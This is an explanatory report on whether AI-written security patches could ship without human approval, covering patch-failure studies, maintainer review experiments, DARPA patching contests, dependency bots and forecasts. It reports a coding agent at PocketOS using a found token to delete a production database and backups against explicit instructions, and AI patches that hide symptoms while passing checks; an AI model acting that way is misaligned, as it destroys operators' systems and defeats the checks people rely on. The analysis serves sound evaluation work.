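An automated check could replace a human reviewer only if it let through no more bad patches than the reviewer does. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because people also approve security patches that don't work and can take months to notice.

### How often ordinary fixes fail

In a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The fixes came from 682 open-source projects and covered vulnerabilities published between 2005 and 2016, before agents could write patches. Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. They found 440 vulnerabilities with follow-up changes more than a day apart and examined 50 of them by hand. In 26 cases the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error, with four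 cases having both problems.

The 7% is projected from those 50 cases to the whole collection. On the same basis, about 11% of the vulnerabilities first received a fix that was incomplete, harmful or both. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses any fault that nobody noticed and any repair that didn't mention the original fix. Developers typically took about a month to correct a new error but half a year to finish an incomplete fix, which users are less likely to notice.

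Stricter procedures don't prevent these failures. The Linux kernel handles security fixes more strictly than other bug fixes, but *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) analyses 2,626 incomplete security fixes. This count doesn't give the kernel's failure rate.

Li and Paxson's 7% describes patches after both the author's work and whatever review the project did, so it doesn't give the reviewers' false-accept rate either. If 13% of the patches were wrong when they reached reviewers, a result of 7% would mean the reviewers missed half of the wrong ones. If 30% were wrong, the reviewers would have missed only about 18% of them. It would be much easier for an automated check to match the first group of reviewers than the second.

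The 7% can't be fairly compared with the 22% of Codex's passing patches that graduate students judged to be symptom fixes. The students looked for faults in every patch, while Li and Paxson could count only faults that developers later came across and repaired. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to read human and AI patches without knowing which were which.

### More scrutiny or worse fixes

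In Terra Security's figures, the share of open-source fixes reported broken within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3%. Patches may not have become much worse, since the wider public catalogue of vulnerabilities also shows a jump in the same year, according to ITPro. The rise came in the spring, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced models for security work, but only approved partners could use those models at first, and Terra doesn't blame AI.

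In Li and Paxson's sample, developers took more than 90 days to complete over half of the incomplete fixes, so a count with a 90-day limit, like Terra's, would have missed many of them. Suppose that 7% of fixes have always been incomplete. Reported rates of 0.5% and 2.3% would then mean that people found one in 14 and one in three of the incomplete fixes within 90 days. The reported rate could therefore have risen almost fivefold because people found incomplete fixes sooner, even if the share of fixes that were incomplete stayed the same.

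Fixes may also have become worse, for example because developers were hurrying or accepting AI-written patches they didn't understand. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly sample fixes from before and after March 2026 and have the same people spend equal time trying to break each one.

Terra's data also suggest why reviewers miss these faults. Terra researcher Oren Yomtov found that broken fixes were especially common for two types of flaw. In one, an attacker makes a server fetch pages it shouldn't, as in the Roundcube case. In the other, called prototype pollution, an attacker alters properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share. Developers usually try to fix both by listing inputs to reject, so an attacker needs only one that isn't on the list.

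Reviewers normally read the diff, which displays the changed lines, but Yomtov advises people to look "just outside the diff". Half of the security fixes in Li and Paxson's collection changed seven lines of code or fewer. Even a patch that small can be harder to check than it looks, because the mistake may be in code that the author should have changed but didn't. In the image library, the diff shows a sensible new line in `read_header` but not `read_metadata`, where the hole remains. A maintainer who remembers that labels can arrive by two routes will probably ask about the other route, which someone reading only the diff has little reason to do.

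### Why maintainers refuse a change

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes one of the more careful tests of maintainers' judgement. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three Python projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged, without knowing which were which. The changes fixed ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

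The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the 265 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. That adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which their own projects had once accepted.

This is less alarming than it may seem, because a refusal doesn't always mean that the reviewer found a defect. When METR asked the maintainers for their reasons, they cited poor style as well as changes that didn't solve the problem or broke other code. On average, they rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the refusals probably concerned finishing touches. Reviewers who send back a security patch over a variable name delay a patch that may work, and users remain exposed in the meantime.

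Maintainers' reasons for refusing changes also shift as models improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The newest model in the experiment dates from 2025, so the current refusal rate may be much lower. An organisation that tracks only the total number of refusals could conclude that its reviewers still catch as many defects as before, when most of their objections now concern style.

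METR's experiment also bears on whether people stop thinking once a tool has approved a change. The maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, so METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. They still rejected about half of the AI-written ones. However, METR paid them by the hour and gave them a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. A volunteer with a long queue has less reason to look for faults after the tests have passed. METR also had no comparison group that wasn't told about the tests, so the experiment can't show how much the information influenced the maintainers.

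### Reading the merge rates for security patches

Two merge rates for AI-assisted security patches look much better. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, the programme run by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, and every submitted Linux kernel backport written by the agent PortGPT.

The 69% rate shows how far maintainers have got through the queue of fixes, and the other 31% are listed as still open, not refused. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, the programme's public tracker, lists 466 fixes merged and 213 open, and its headline totals have no category for refused patches. The rate could rise to 100% if maintainers accepted every open fix, or stay near 69% if they refused them all.

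Maintainers also see a selected set of patches, because security engineers check the findings first and then help with patches and tests, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Each participating project gets a week of an engineer's time, Trail of Bits says. A high merge rate under these conditions is evidence that agents and experts together produce patches that maintainers want, but it isn't a basis for predicting what would happen if the agents sent their patches directly.

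A patch that is never merged may still have been correct, because maintainers sometimes prefer to write their own. During the programme's first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote several fixes themselves after engineers privately reported the flaws, according to Trail of Bits (2026). The maintainers of the web server freenginx also replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, but their version contained a bug that let a client crash the server, according to flyingpenguin.

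PortGPT's perfect record comes from an easier task. The hardest part of patching is deciding what the right fix is, and for a backport the project has already accepted a fix that the reviewer can use for comparison. The agent's developers also chose which backports to submit. The result supports using agents for backports, perhaps with lighter review, but it provides little evidence about patches for new vulnerabilities.

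### More findings than people can handle

Many reports never get as far as a decision about a patch. Lbath and colleagues compared how often different programmes' reports led to a fix:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Built into the project's own workflow** | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | |
| Google's Project Zero, human researchers | 376 | 93% |
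| Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | |
| syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent that hunts for bug bounties | 1,060 | 12% |

Patch the Planet can have both a 69% merge rate and a 24% fix rate because most of its reports don't have a patch yet.

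Fix rates can be low even when most reports are genuine. By June 2025, companies had closed 886 of XBOW's reports and judged 72% of those to be genuine, but they had fixed only 130 of the flaws it reported. Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in fix rates to the way reports arrive, because the programmes differ in the software they examined, the severity of the flaws and the time maintainers have had. AI is also not the only reason for the backlog, since Syzbot's 26% comes from reports sent between 2019 and 2023, before language models were finding many flaws.

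Bad reports use up the same people's time. Only about 5% of the reports sent to the file-transfer tool curl in 2025 were valid. Quality has since improved, and by October 2026 curl's lead maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports. But good reports create more work, because each one needs a patch and a reviewer.

*A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) notes that open-source maintainers typically lack both a security background and adequate funding. Maintainers in the study also described pressure to review reports. Human sign-off on a small project may therefore mean that an unpaid generalist reads the patch in their spare time, and an automated check could match that reviewer long before it could match Chrome's security team.

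Larger vendors seem to be coping so far with the rise in publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same period of 2026. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but based on only 28 fixes. Chrome's median was 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 in 2020 to 2023.

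Steady turnaround times could mean that vendors have hired more people, that AI is doing more of the preparation, or that each patch gets less attention. If a team has 40 hours a week for review and its weekly workload rises from 40 patches to 90, it can keep up only by cutting the average review from an hour to about 27 minutes. The recorded delay would stay the same, and the extra mistakes might not appear for months.

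Lbath and colleagues advise organisations that fund security work to pay for review, patches and backports rather than more findings. They also want anyone who uses AI to find flaws to confirm each flaw and send a proposed fix with it. Maintainers would then not have to write the patch themselves, but they would still have to judge whether it was right.

### A person and an automated check together

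People and automated checks tend to miss different mistakes. Human review seems most useful when a patch conflicts with how the project is supposed to work, or when it hides a symptom without removing the cause, as the patches that survived fuzzing in the study by Wang and colleagues did. Team Atlanta also had to read patches manually to find those that passed every automated check but did not correctly fix the flaw.

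Reviewers are less reliable when the fault is outside the diff or depends on an exact number. The kernel maintainers' off-by-one error in the Copy Fail fix is an example. A fuzzer can try millions of inputs, so it has a better chance of finding a crash that occurs only at one particular length.

In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 bugs, and would have accepted a fix for only one of the bugs, so the tests caught little that the maintainers would have missed. The maintainers agreed with the tests partly because they were strict in general, and the result may not hold for memory-safety bugs, which are hard to spot by reading. The tests would still have saved them the time they spent on those 31 changes.

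The benefit of combining an automated check with human review depends on how carefully people review patches that have already passed the check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the check alone accepts 40 of 100 wrong patches and a careful reviewer alone accepts 30. If their mistakes are unrelated and both must approve a patch, only 12 wrong patches get through. But if the reviewer trusts the check and approves 80% of the wrong patches it has passed, 32 get through, which is fewer than with the check alone but slightly more than with the careful reviewer alone.

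If both an automated check and a human reviewer must approve each patch, adding the reviewer can't increase the number of wrong patches that get through. But review can add days of delay and block good patches, and a reviewer who approves everything adds only delay. An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss bad patches by occasionally placing known bad ones in the review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from being merged. If reviewers approve 20 out of 50, their false-accept rate is about 40%, and the organisation can run the automated check on the same 50 patches to compare.

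## Lessons from changes that already ship without individual approval

In two DARPA contests, machines patched software with no person involved. Many organisations also install updates that none of their staff has read. Both cases provide evidence about what goes wrong when nobody approves each change.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven computer systems competed in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers gave each system the same small network programs, all with hidden flaws. Over 96 rounds, the systems attacked their rivals' copies and replaced their own with patched versions.

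In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they and the other organisers scored each program in each round by multiplying three numbers. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed functional tests or used over 5% more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. The third number, from 1 to 2, rewarded successful attacks on rivals. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round, to reflect the expense of downtime in real life.

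The table shows this formula's results for one program in one round, multiplied by 100 as in the official totals and excluding the bonus for attacks.

| State of the program | No rival has a working attack | A rival has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original left in place | 200 | 100 |
| Round in which the system installs a patch | 0 | 0 |
| Patch works and costs no speed | 200 | 200 |
| Patch works but lowers availability by 20% | 160 | 160 |

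A system that patched after an attack lost 100 points in that round but gained 100 in each later round in which the attack would have continued, so a good patch quickly made up for the loss. But rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, and a system that patched any of the others usually lost 200 points without preventing an attack. Price and colleagues conclude that the systems would have scored higher if they had waited for an attack before patching.

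In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) recalculated the results from DARPA's data and found that a system that did nothing for all 96 rounds would have come third and won $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, had stopped acting for roughly the last 30 rounds. The do-nothing score may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs would have worked against the originals.

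Patching could still be worthwhile. A break-in lost the defender half a round's points, but a hospital that loses its patient records can't make up for it in the next round. Even a correct patch has a downside, which most patching benchmarks leave out.

The systems also handled their own mistakes badly. At least two of them seriously slowed their services with faulty patches. One left a patch in place after the referee had reported that the service no longer worked, because its developers had, at the last minute, removed the code for responding to such reports. Another restored the original program whenever availability fell, so it sometimes withdrew good patches when the cause was a different program using up the same machine's processor. An organisation that relies on automatic rollback will have the same difficulty if it installs many patches at once and can't tell which one caused the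 trouble.

The teams also found a way around the scoring. The organisers wanted targeted repairs rather than general defences, so they penalised extra memory and processing. The programs were so small that even a minor addition would have looked large, so the organisers padded each one with an unnecessary PDF file and a calculation on it. Teams could remove the padding and use the savings for general defences. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites the contest as a warning that reducing security to a single number can encourage bad decisions.

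### The AI Cyber Challenge

The 2016 contest used programs written for the event. For the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025, DARPA used real open-source projects in C and Java, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted most of the flaws itself. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The teams could not intervene after starting their systems, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

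Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted only if an input could crash the program through one of the supplied test harnesses. The organisers checked patches with the projects' public tests and could add their own tests, which the competing systems might not be able to run. They also ran all seven teams' proofs of vulnerability against each patch, and examined patches by hand after the contest.

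In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge competition, a patch earned 3 to 6 points and a proof of vulnerability 1 to 2, with faster submissions earning more. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total for the individual challenge, but only slightly at first. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by competitors and organisers, reports that a team lost 6% of its points if half its submissions were wrong and 13% if 60% were wrong. Even so, the security company Theori would have finished second without these penalties.

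Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. No single system did as well. The total of 63 is DARPA's corrected count, published in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Xu and colleagues use DARPA's original count of 70.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of about $152 per task. That average covers every successful submission, including proofs of vulnerability and assessments of other tools' bug reports, so it is not the cost of a patch alone. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. This overstates the cost of a patch, because the money also paid for finding the flaws and several teams often fixed the same one. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

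### Wrong patches in the contest

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents, Claude Code and a minimal patching agent called MultiRetrieval. Both ran on models available in 2025. The researchers supplied a proof of vulnerability for each flaw, ran the automatic checks on the patches and had two experts examine those that passed.

Of 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, 20 (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval. Some patches capped the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause of an endless loop. One fixed a flaw in a program that unpacks archives but also rewrote harmless links inside them, and the tests didn't cover those links. Another removed a line that freed memory, so the program used more and more of it.

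The best contest systems had a lower share of wrong patches than the simpler agents. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 16% for the winner, Team Atlanta, and 21% for Trail of Bits, which came second. The comparison is rough because the contest figures come from scored submissions and may include faults other than a wrong fix. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, which the researchers attribute to the team's strict filtering, including five minutes of fuzzing per patch, and to which flaws it happened to patch.

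At Team Atlanta's error rate, a company that installed 100 patches without review would install about 16 wrong ones. Models have improved since the contest, but the systems also had an easier job there than they would at most companies.

### From planted flaws to production

Many of the planted flaws were simple to fix. Either of the two simpler agents could correctly patch about half of them. Some were back doors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", and an agent only had to delete them. Lbath and colleagues class results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence because the organisers prepared the targets for an evaluation. They draw conclusions only from direct evidence on real software.

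The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12, or 48%. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. These numbers are small, but they suggest that success on planted flaws overstates success on real ones.

The referee in a contest also knows where the planted flaws are and has a working attack for each. Seven teams contribute further attacks, and experts review the patches afterwards. But a company with a newly discovered flaw may have only one proof of vulnerability and a test suite of uncertain quality. Some of its flaws, such as the permission bug in the online shop, will never cause a crash.

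The rule that nobody could touch the systems mattered as much as the quality of their patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, stability explains most of the difference between the teams' scores. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which may have brought down the systems in second and third place. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. In a company, an engineer could restart a stalled system, but somebody has to notice that it has stopped, because a patching service that has run out of disk space may look like one that has found nothing to fix.

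After the final, the teams used their systems on real projects, working with the maintainers. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt the systems to find real flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write easy-to-read reports. Critical infrastructure operators were slow to adopt the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five, and some others were interested but couldn't get permission.

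### SapFix at Facebook

Facebook had automated much of this process for ordinary bugs by 2018. One tool, Sapienz, tested its Android app for crashes, and another, SapFix, proposed repairs. For simple cases, SapFix undid all or part of the change that had introduced the crash. Otherwise it applied a template based on engineers' earlier fixes or, if no template fit, tried small changes to the code where the crash occurred. It then tested whether each candidate compiled, removed the crash and caused no new ones.

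Facebook still required an engineer to approve the fix before it went into the app, even though conditions were unusually favourable. It owned the code, had its own testing system and often knew which recent change had caused the bug. Most of the bugs had no attacker looking for a way around the repair.

SapFix is evidence that an organisation can get much of the benefit of automation without giving up approval. The engineer no longer had to find the crash or write the first repair, and only had to judge a candidate that had already passed the tests. SapFix predates today's language models, so its limits are weak evidence of what current agents can write.

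### Dependency bots and silent updates

Far more unattended changes come from tools that install other people's fixes. GitHub's Dependabot looks for projects that use outside code with a known vulnerability and opens a pull request to update that code to a fixed version. Developers can review each request or configure the project to merge such requests automatically once the tests pass.

Developers merged 65% of Dependabot's security updates, most of them within a day, according to an earlier study cited in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022). The other 35% weren't necessarily faulty, since a project may have replaced the dependency or ignored the request. A reported 3% of automatic updates broke the build. These failures are easier to handle because the project discovers them before shipping. An update that builds but changes how the program behaves is more dangerous, and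 *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) cites research showing that projects often have poor tests for catching such changes.

Dependabot can partly make up for this by showing how the same update fared in other projects' tests. If hundreds of projects have moved from version 2.1 to 2.2 without trouble, the next one will probably be able to as well. But no other project has tested a patch that an agent has just written for one company's login system.

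Silent updates install without asking anyone. By one measure, half of vulnerable machines had a patch within 27 days when updates were silent, compared with 41 days when users installed them by hand. Silent updating may not account for the whole difference, since the companies that use it may also be better at distributing patches. Even 27 days is slow, because attackers often begin to exploit a flaw within a few days. Machines that are switched off or waiting for a restart don't update, even if their owners are willing.

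Automatic updates remove approval at installation, but a person has usually written and reviewed the new version before Chrome installs it or Dependabot proposes it. Their success is therefore good evidence for dropping the operator's approval but much weaker evidence for letting an agent merge its own fix.

It also means a decision by one project can affect many others. Suppose the maintainers of the image library let an agent merge security fixes unread, and the browsers and photo apps that use it accept its updates automatically. A wrong patch could then reach millions of machines without anyone having read it, even though each organisation had removed only one approval.

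Anyone who installs updates automatically must also trust the people who wrote them. In the 2016 contest, systems could download and reuse one another's patched programs. Several teams put back doors in theirs so that they could break into any rival that did. No rival reused those programs, but they show why a working patch may still be unsafe to accept from a stranger.

### CrowdStrike and PocketOS

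On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. It was a data file describing what Falcon should look for. The file required 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automatic validator, but a bug in the validator let it through.

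The main missing safeguard was a staged rollout. CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind, but it sent this kind of data file to everyone at once. If it had first tried the file on a few hundred machines, it would have seen them crash within minutes. A human reviewer might well have missed the mismatch between the file and the program that read it, because finding it required comparing the two.

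CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. Rollback works only if the machine can still receive the correction. A staged rollout of AI-written security patches would protect well against this kind of failure but poorly against an incomplete fix, which causes no crashes.

PocketOS, a software company, lost its production database in April 2026 because a coding agent had too much access. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found an access token that worked across the whole account. It used the token to delete the live database and several backups in nine seconds, according to TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*. The agent had explicit instructions not to do anything destructive.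 It wrote afterwards that it had guessed without checking its assumptions.

In the TechRadar opinion piece, a co-founder of the security company Mondoo argues mainly for making agents' reasoning visible. That would help investigators, but nobody can read an agent's reasoning and intervene within nine seconds. His other recommendation, never to give a staging agent credentials that reach production, would have prevented the deletion. Backups that the same token couldn't delete would have limited the damage.

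Code review probably wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted the database without merging any code. A company that requires a named person to approve every patch is still exposed in the same way if the agent writing the patches can find a password for the live system.

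## How experts have formed their views on the timeline

Experts have said much more about when AI will be able to write security patches than about when people will stop approving them. The closest survey evidence comes from one survey of experts who estimated when AI could do the technical work alone, and another of practitioners who described how they already use it. Neither survey was designed to estimate when human sign-off will end.

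### When experts expect AI to do the work

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In the first version, posted in April 2025, they based this prediction on a review of research and reported attacks and on a simple economic model of when an attack pays. In the October 2025 edition, they added an expert survey and reached the same conclusion. Of the 129 people who opened the questionnaire, 34 completed it.

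The respondents knew AI better than they knew security. Of the 47 who described their familiarity with language models and agents, 33 said they were experts or very familiar with them. Of the 43 who reported their cybersecurity experience, 22 had three years or less, although 14 had more than ten.

The survey asked when AI could perform nine defensive tasks "without human intervention besides providing necessary inputs". Respondents were to consider feasibility and practicality in a fairly difficult case, such as a company network whose Linux servers contain both known and unknown flaws. Three of the tasks involved patching:

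- writing patches that fix vulnerabilities and keep existing functions working (19 answers)
- deploying patches, including configuration, dependencies and conflicts (18 answers)
- writing and deploying patches for compiled programs (22 answers).

People chose from six answers: AI can already do this, within two years, in 3–5 years, in 6–10 years, later than that, or never. The average across the nine tasks was 2.8 on a scale numbering these answers from 1 to 6, just below the 3 that stands for "in 3–5 years". That answer covers late 2028 to late 2030, counting from October 2025.

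The paper gives no separate averages for the patching tasks. They probably lie between 1.7 (blocking phishing messages) and 3.4 (finding the root causes of vulnerabilities), which the paper presents as the early and late ends of the range. Even a published average would be imprecise. If the 19 answers on writing patches varied as much as the answers overall, chance alone could move their average by about 0.7 of a step either way.

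Small differences in wording may also have affected the answers. The root-cause question was about "all vulnerabilities", whereas the detection questions were about "most". An expert who thinks AI can diagnose 95% of flaws could reasonably give a late date for the root-cause question and an early one for detection. A late date for diagnosing all flaws also doesn't rule out an early date for patching. A correct patch has to remove the root cause, but an organisation could let agents patch the flaws they diagnose reliably long before they can diagnose every flaw.

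Approving a patch was not one of the nine tasks. A respondent could believe that AI already writes good patches and still want a maintainer to read each one. Another respondent with the same view of what AI can do might give a later date because they took "without human intervention" to exclude the maintainer.

The respondents did consider adoption when answering a different question, about whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. On a scale where 50 means an equal benefit and lower numbers mean attackers benefit more, their average was 34 for the next two years and 50 for the next ten. One respondent wrote that defenders "may take longer to trust and adopt AI tools in critical workflows". Another pointed out that an automated defence may conflict with the interests of someone else in the organisation. These comments are more relevant to sign-off than the timeline answers, but they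 don't include dates.

Respondents also expected deployment to benefit least from AI over the next three to five years, rating it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for detecting attacks. When Guo and colleagues reviewed the literature, they found no specific work on using AI to deploy fixes. The experts may have known something about deployment that wasn't in the literature, or they may have noticed the same lack of research. OpenAI has since described agents that check whether a fix has reached live systems, so people answering today might rate deployment higher.

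### How practitioners already use it

*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) reports a survey of present practice among 60 security practitioners in 27 countries, conducted between March and May 2025. The researchers recruited through Freelancer.com, a marketplace for contract work, where they received 117 applications and approached another 436 people. After checking profiles and questioning candidates by chat, they invited 94. Participants needed at least a year of professional experience, and the researchers screened the answers for text written by AI.

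The practitioners reported how often they used AI tools, conventional scanners, manual review and outside services. They also named the AI tools they used to find, assess, repair and disclose vulnerabilities, and described how they checked the results. Of the AI users, 69% were satisfied. They valued the tools' speed and coverage but complained about false alarms, missing context and a lack of trust. Kholoosi and colleagues found that people and company rules typically filter what the tools produce.

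The 69% is weak evidence of whether practitioners would give up that filter. Someone may be satisfied with a tool that is wrong a third of the time if they can quickly spot its mistakes, but would be much less satisfied if those mistakes went straight to customers. Contractors may also have little say in their clients' approval rules. The answers are a useful record of early 2025, but the tools have improved a great deal since then, as Team Atlanta's tests showed.

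### What named people have predicted

In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (June 2025) wrote that AI would take over more of the search for flaws while people decided which ones mattered. Dave Aitel works at OpenAI, and Dan Geer is a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. They thought judging whether an attacker could realistically exploit a flaw was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities", because it depends on how a particular system is configured and what else protects it. They also expected AI systems to make security decisions that people can't understand, but they didn't say when organisations would stop requiring human approval for those decisions.

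The table compares their statement with others by people who build or sell these tools or study their effects.

| Date | Who | What AI does | Whether a person must approve the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Aitel and Geer | Takes over more of the search for flaws | No forecast |
| October 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Writes patches, with automated checking in the long term | People still needed for checking; no end date |
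| June 2026 | Jessurun and Franklin, TRM Labs | Proposes updates to vulnerable dependencies | Plan to merge the narrowest recurring changes automatically in the second half of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kilian and Ingram, Google | Supplies patches with bug reports | Google's own review is temporary; maintainers still decide |
| 2026 | Tim Jarrett, Veracode | Handles some types of flaw | Too early to let agents merge freely |
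| November 2026 | John Hultquist, Google | Defends systems against automated attacks | No forecast |

The table has only one date for ending an approval, TRM's, and it is a company's plan for a narrow group of its own changes. It gives little guidance on when Chrome or the Linux kernel might do the same. Kilian and Ingram expect only Google's own review to end, and they give no date.

Some forecasts concern the number of flaws. In August 2026, Heather Adkins of Google projected a surge in findings. Projects would then need more patches, but the forecast doesn't settle who will approve them. A project could respond by letting agents merge simple fixes, accepting fewer reports, or requiring each reporter to supply a tested patch. The Linux kernel's rules for AI-written code cover what maintainers accept now, not when they might relax those rules.

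Policy bodies have also been vague about dates. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts near-term risks and potential long-term benefits. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends using advanced models to find vulnerabilities and having technical experts, often with the help of those models, develop and deploy the patches. It recommends doing this quickly, but still with people involved.

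### Readings of "autonomous"

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it acted autonomously. Lbath and colleagues rate agents on a scale from A0 to A5, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At A4, an agent completes a task on a given target without human intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. Having a person check the result afterwards doesn't change the level, because the researchers use such checks to measure how often the agent is right.

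An agent also has to be right most of the time to qualify for a level. In principle, an agent that wrote 100 patches unaided could reach A4 with 51 correct, even if a maintainer read all 100 and rejected the other 49. The researchers record accuracy separately and reserve their "expert" category for agents whose results are correct about as often as an expert's, or roughly nine times in ten where no expert rate is available. Accuracy matters most to anyone considering removing maintainer sign-off, and a headline that gives only the autonomy level omits it.

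Lbath and colleagues conclude that, by this definition, agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention by October 2025. In the same month, Guo and colleagues published a survey whose average answer was that such tasks were years away. Both results can be right, because an agent needs only some successes on real software to reach a level, whereas the survey question covered a general and fairly difficult case. Neither result shows that a project could safely merge the patches without anyone reading them.

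A forecasting question about sign-off would have to specify which approval disappears, for which patches and in how many organisations. One example might be: "By the end of 2028, will any of the 20 most widely used open-source projects merge agent-written fixes for newly found vulnerabilities without a named person approving each one?" Changing "any" to "most" would probably move a forecaster's date by years. If "merge" were changed to "install", the question would already be largely settled, because browsers install updates silently. TRM's plan wouldn't count under the original wording because TRM isn't an open-source project and the fixes in its dependency updates usually come from someone else.

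### Experience, scores and incidents

People who use patching agents every day learn things that benchmark scores don't measure, such as how long it takes to confirm that a patch is right. This experience partly explains Xint's decision not to automate the last step. But it is limited to the projects people work on, and it quickly becomes dated. An engineer who gave up on agents in 2025 may not have noticed that newer ones fix the same bugs, and an engineer whose project has excellent tests may expect too much of agents on other projects.

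Benchmark scores are easier to compare over time, and many forecasts rely on them. In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), Dawn Song of UC Berkeley argues that the balance is shifting towards attackers, citing tests her group helped to build. Agents' success rates were climbing quickly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 67% when allowed more attempts. Models could also find unknown flaws for a few dollars. Song also says hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy patches. The test results support a forecast that AI will improve, but the hospital figure reflects equipment, staffing and procedures, which need not improve at the same rate.

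Song is also one of the researchers behind the expert survey and the prediction published with it, so the talk and the paper are not independent evidence for the same view. Counting them separately overstates how much experts agree.

Recent incidents can push opinion in either direction. In November 2026, Google reported an automated attack system, and there were outages that officials linked to hurried patching. A threat intelligence analyst may have paid more attention to Google's report and concluded that review takes too long, while an airline's operations manager probably remembers the outages. Neither event shows how often unreviewed AI patches fail.

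### Who gains from a forecast

Most of the people with first-hand knowledge work for companies with something to sell. An AI developer benefits if customers believe that agents can patch software alone, and a firm that sells code review benefits if they believe agents can't. But an AI developer also has a reason to keep people responsible for the final decision, since it could otherwise take the blame for a patch that takes a bank's systems offline.

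Statements that go against the speaker's commercial interest deserve somewhat more weight. Anthropic sells the models that write patches, so its advice to keep expert reviewers for now is more informative than the same advice from 1Password. But the advice may also protect Anthropic from liability, and it leaves the company free to change its position with the next model. TRM's plan is also informative, because the company would suffer much of the damage if its agents merged something harmful.

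Volunteer maintainers gain little if a vendor's forecast proves right, and a bad patch damages their project. Many are also short of time, which could lead some to welcome automation and others to refuse all AI-written code to keep their queues manageable. A maintainer's opposition is therefore a judgement partly about patch quality and partly about how much more work they can take on.

### How well experts have judged progress

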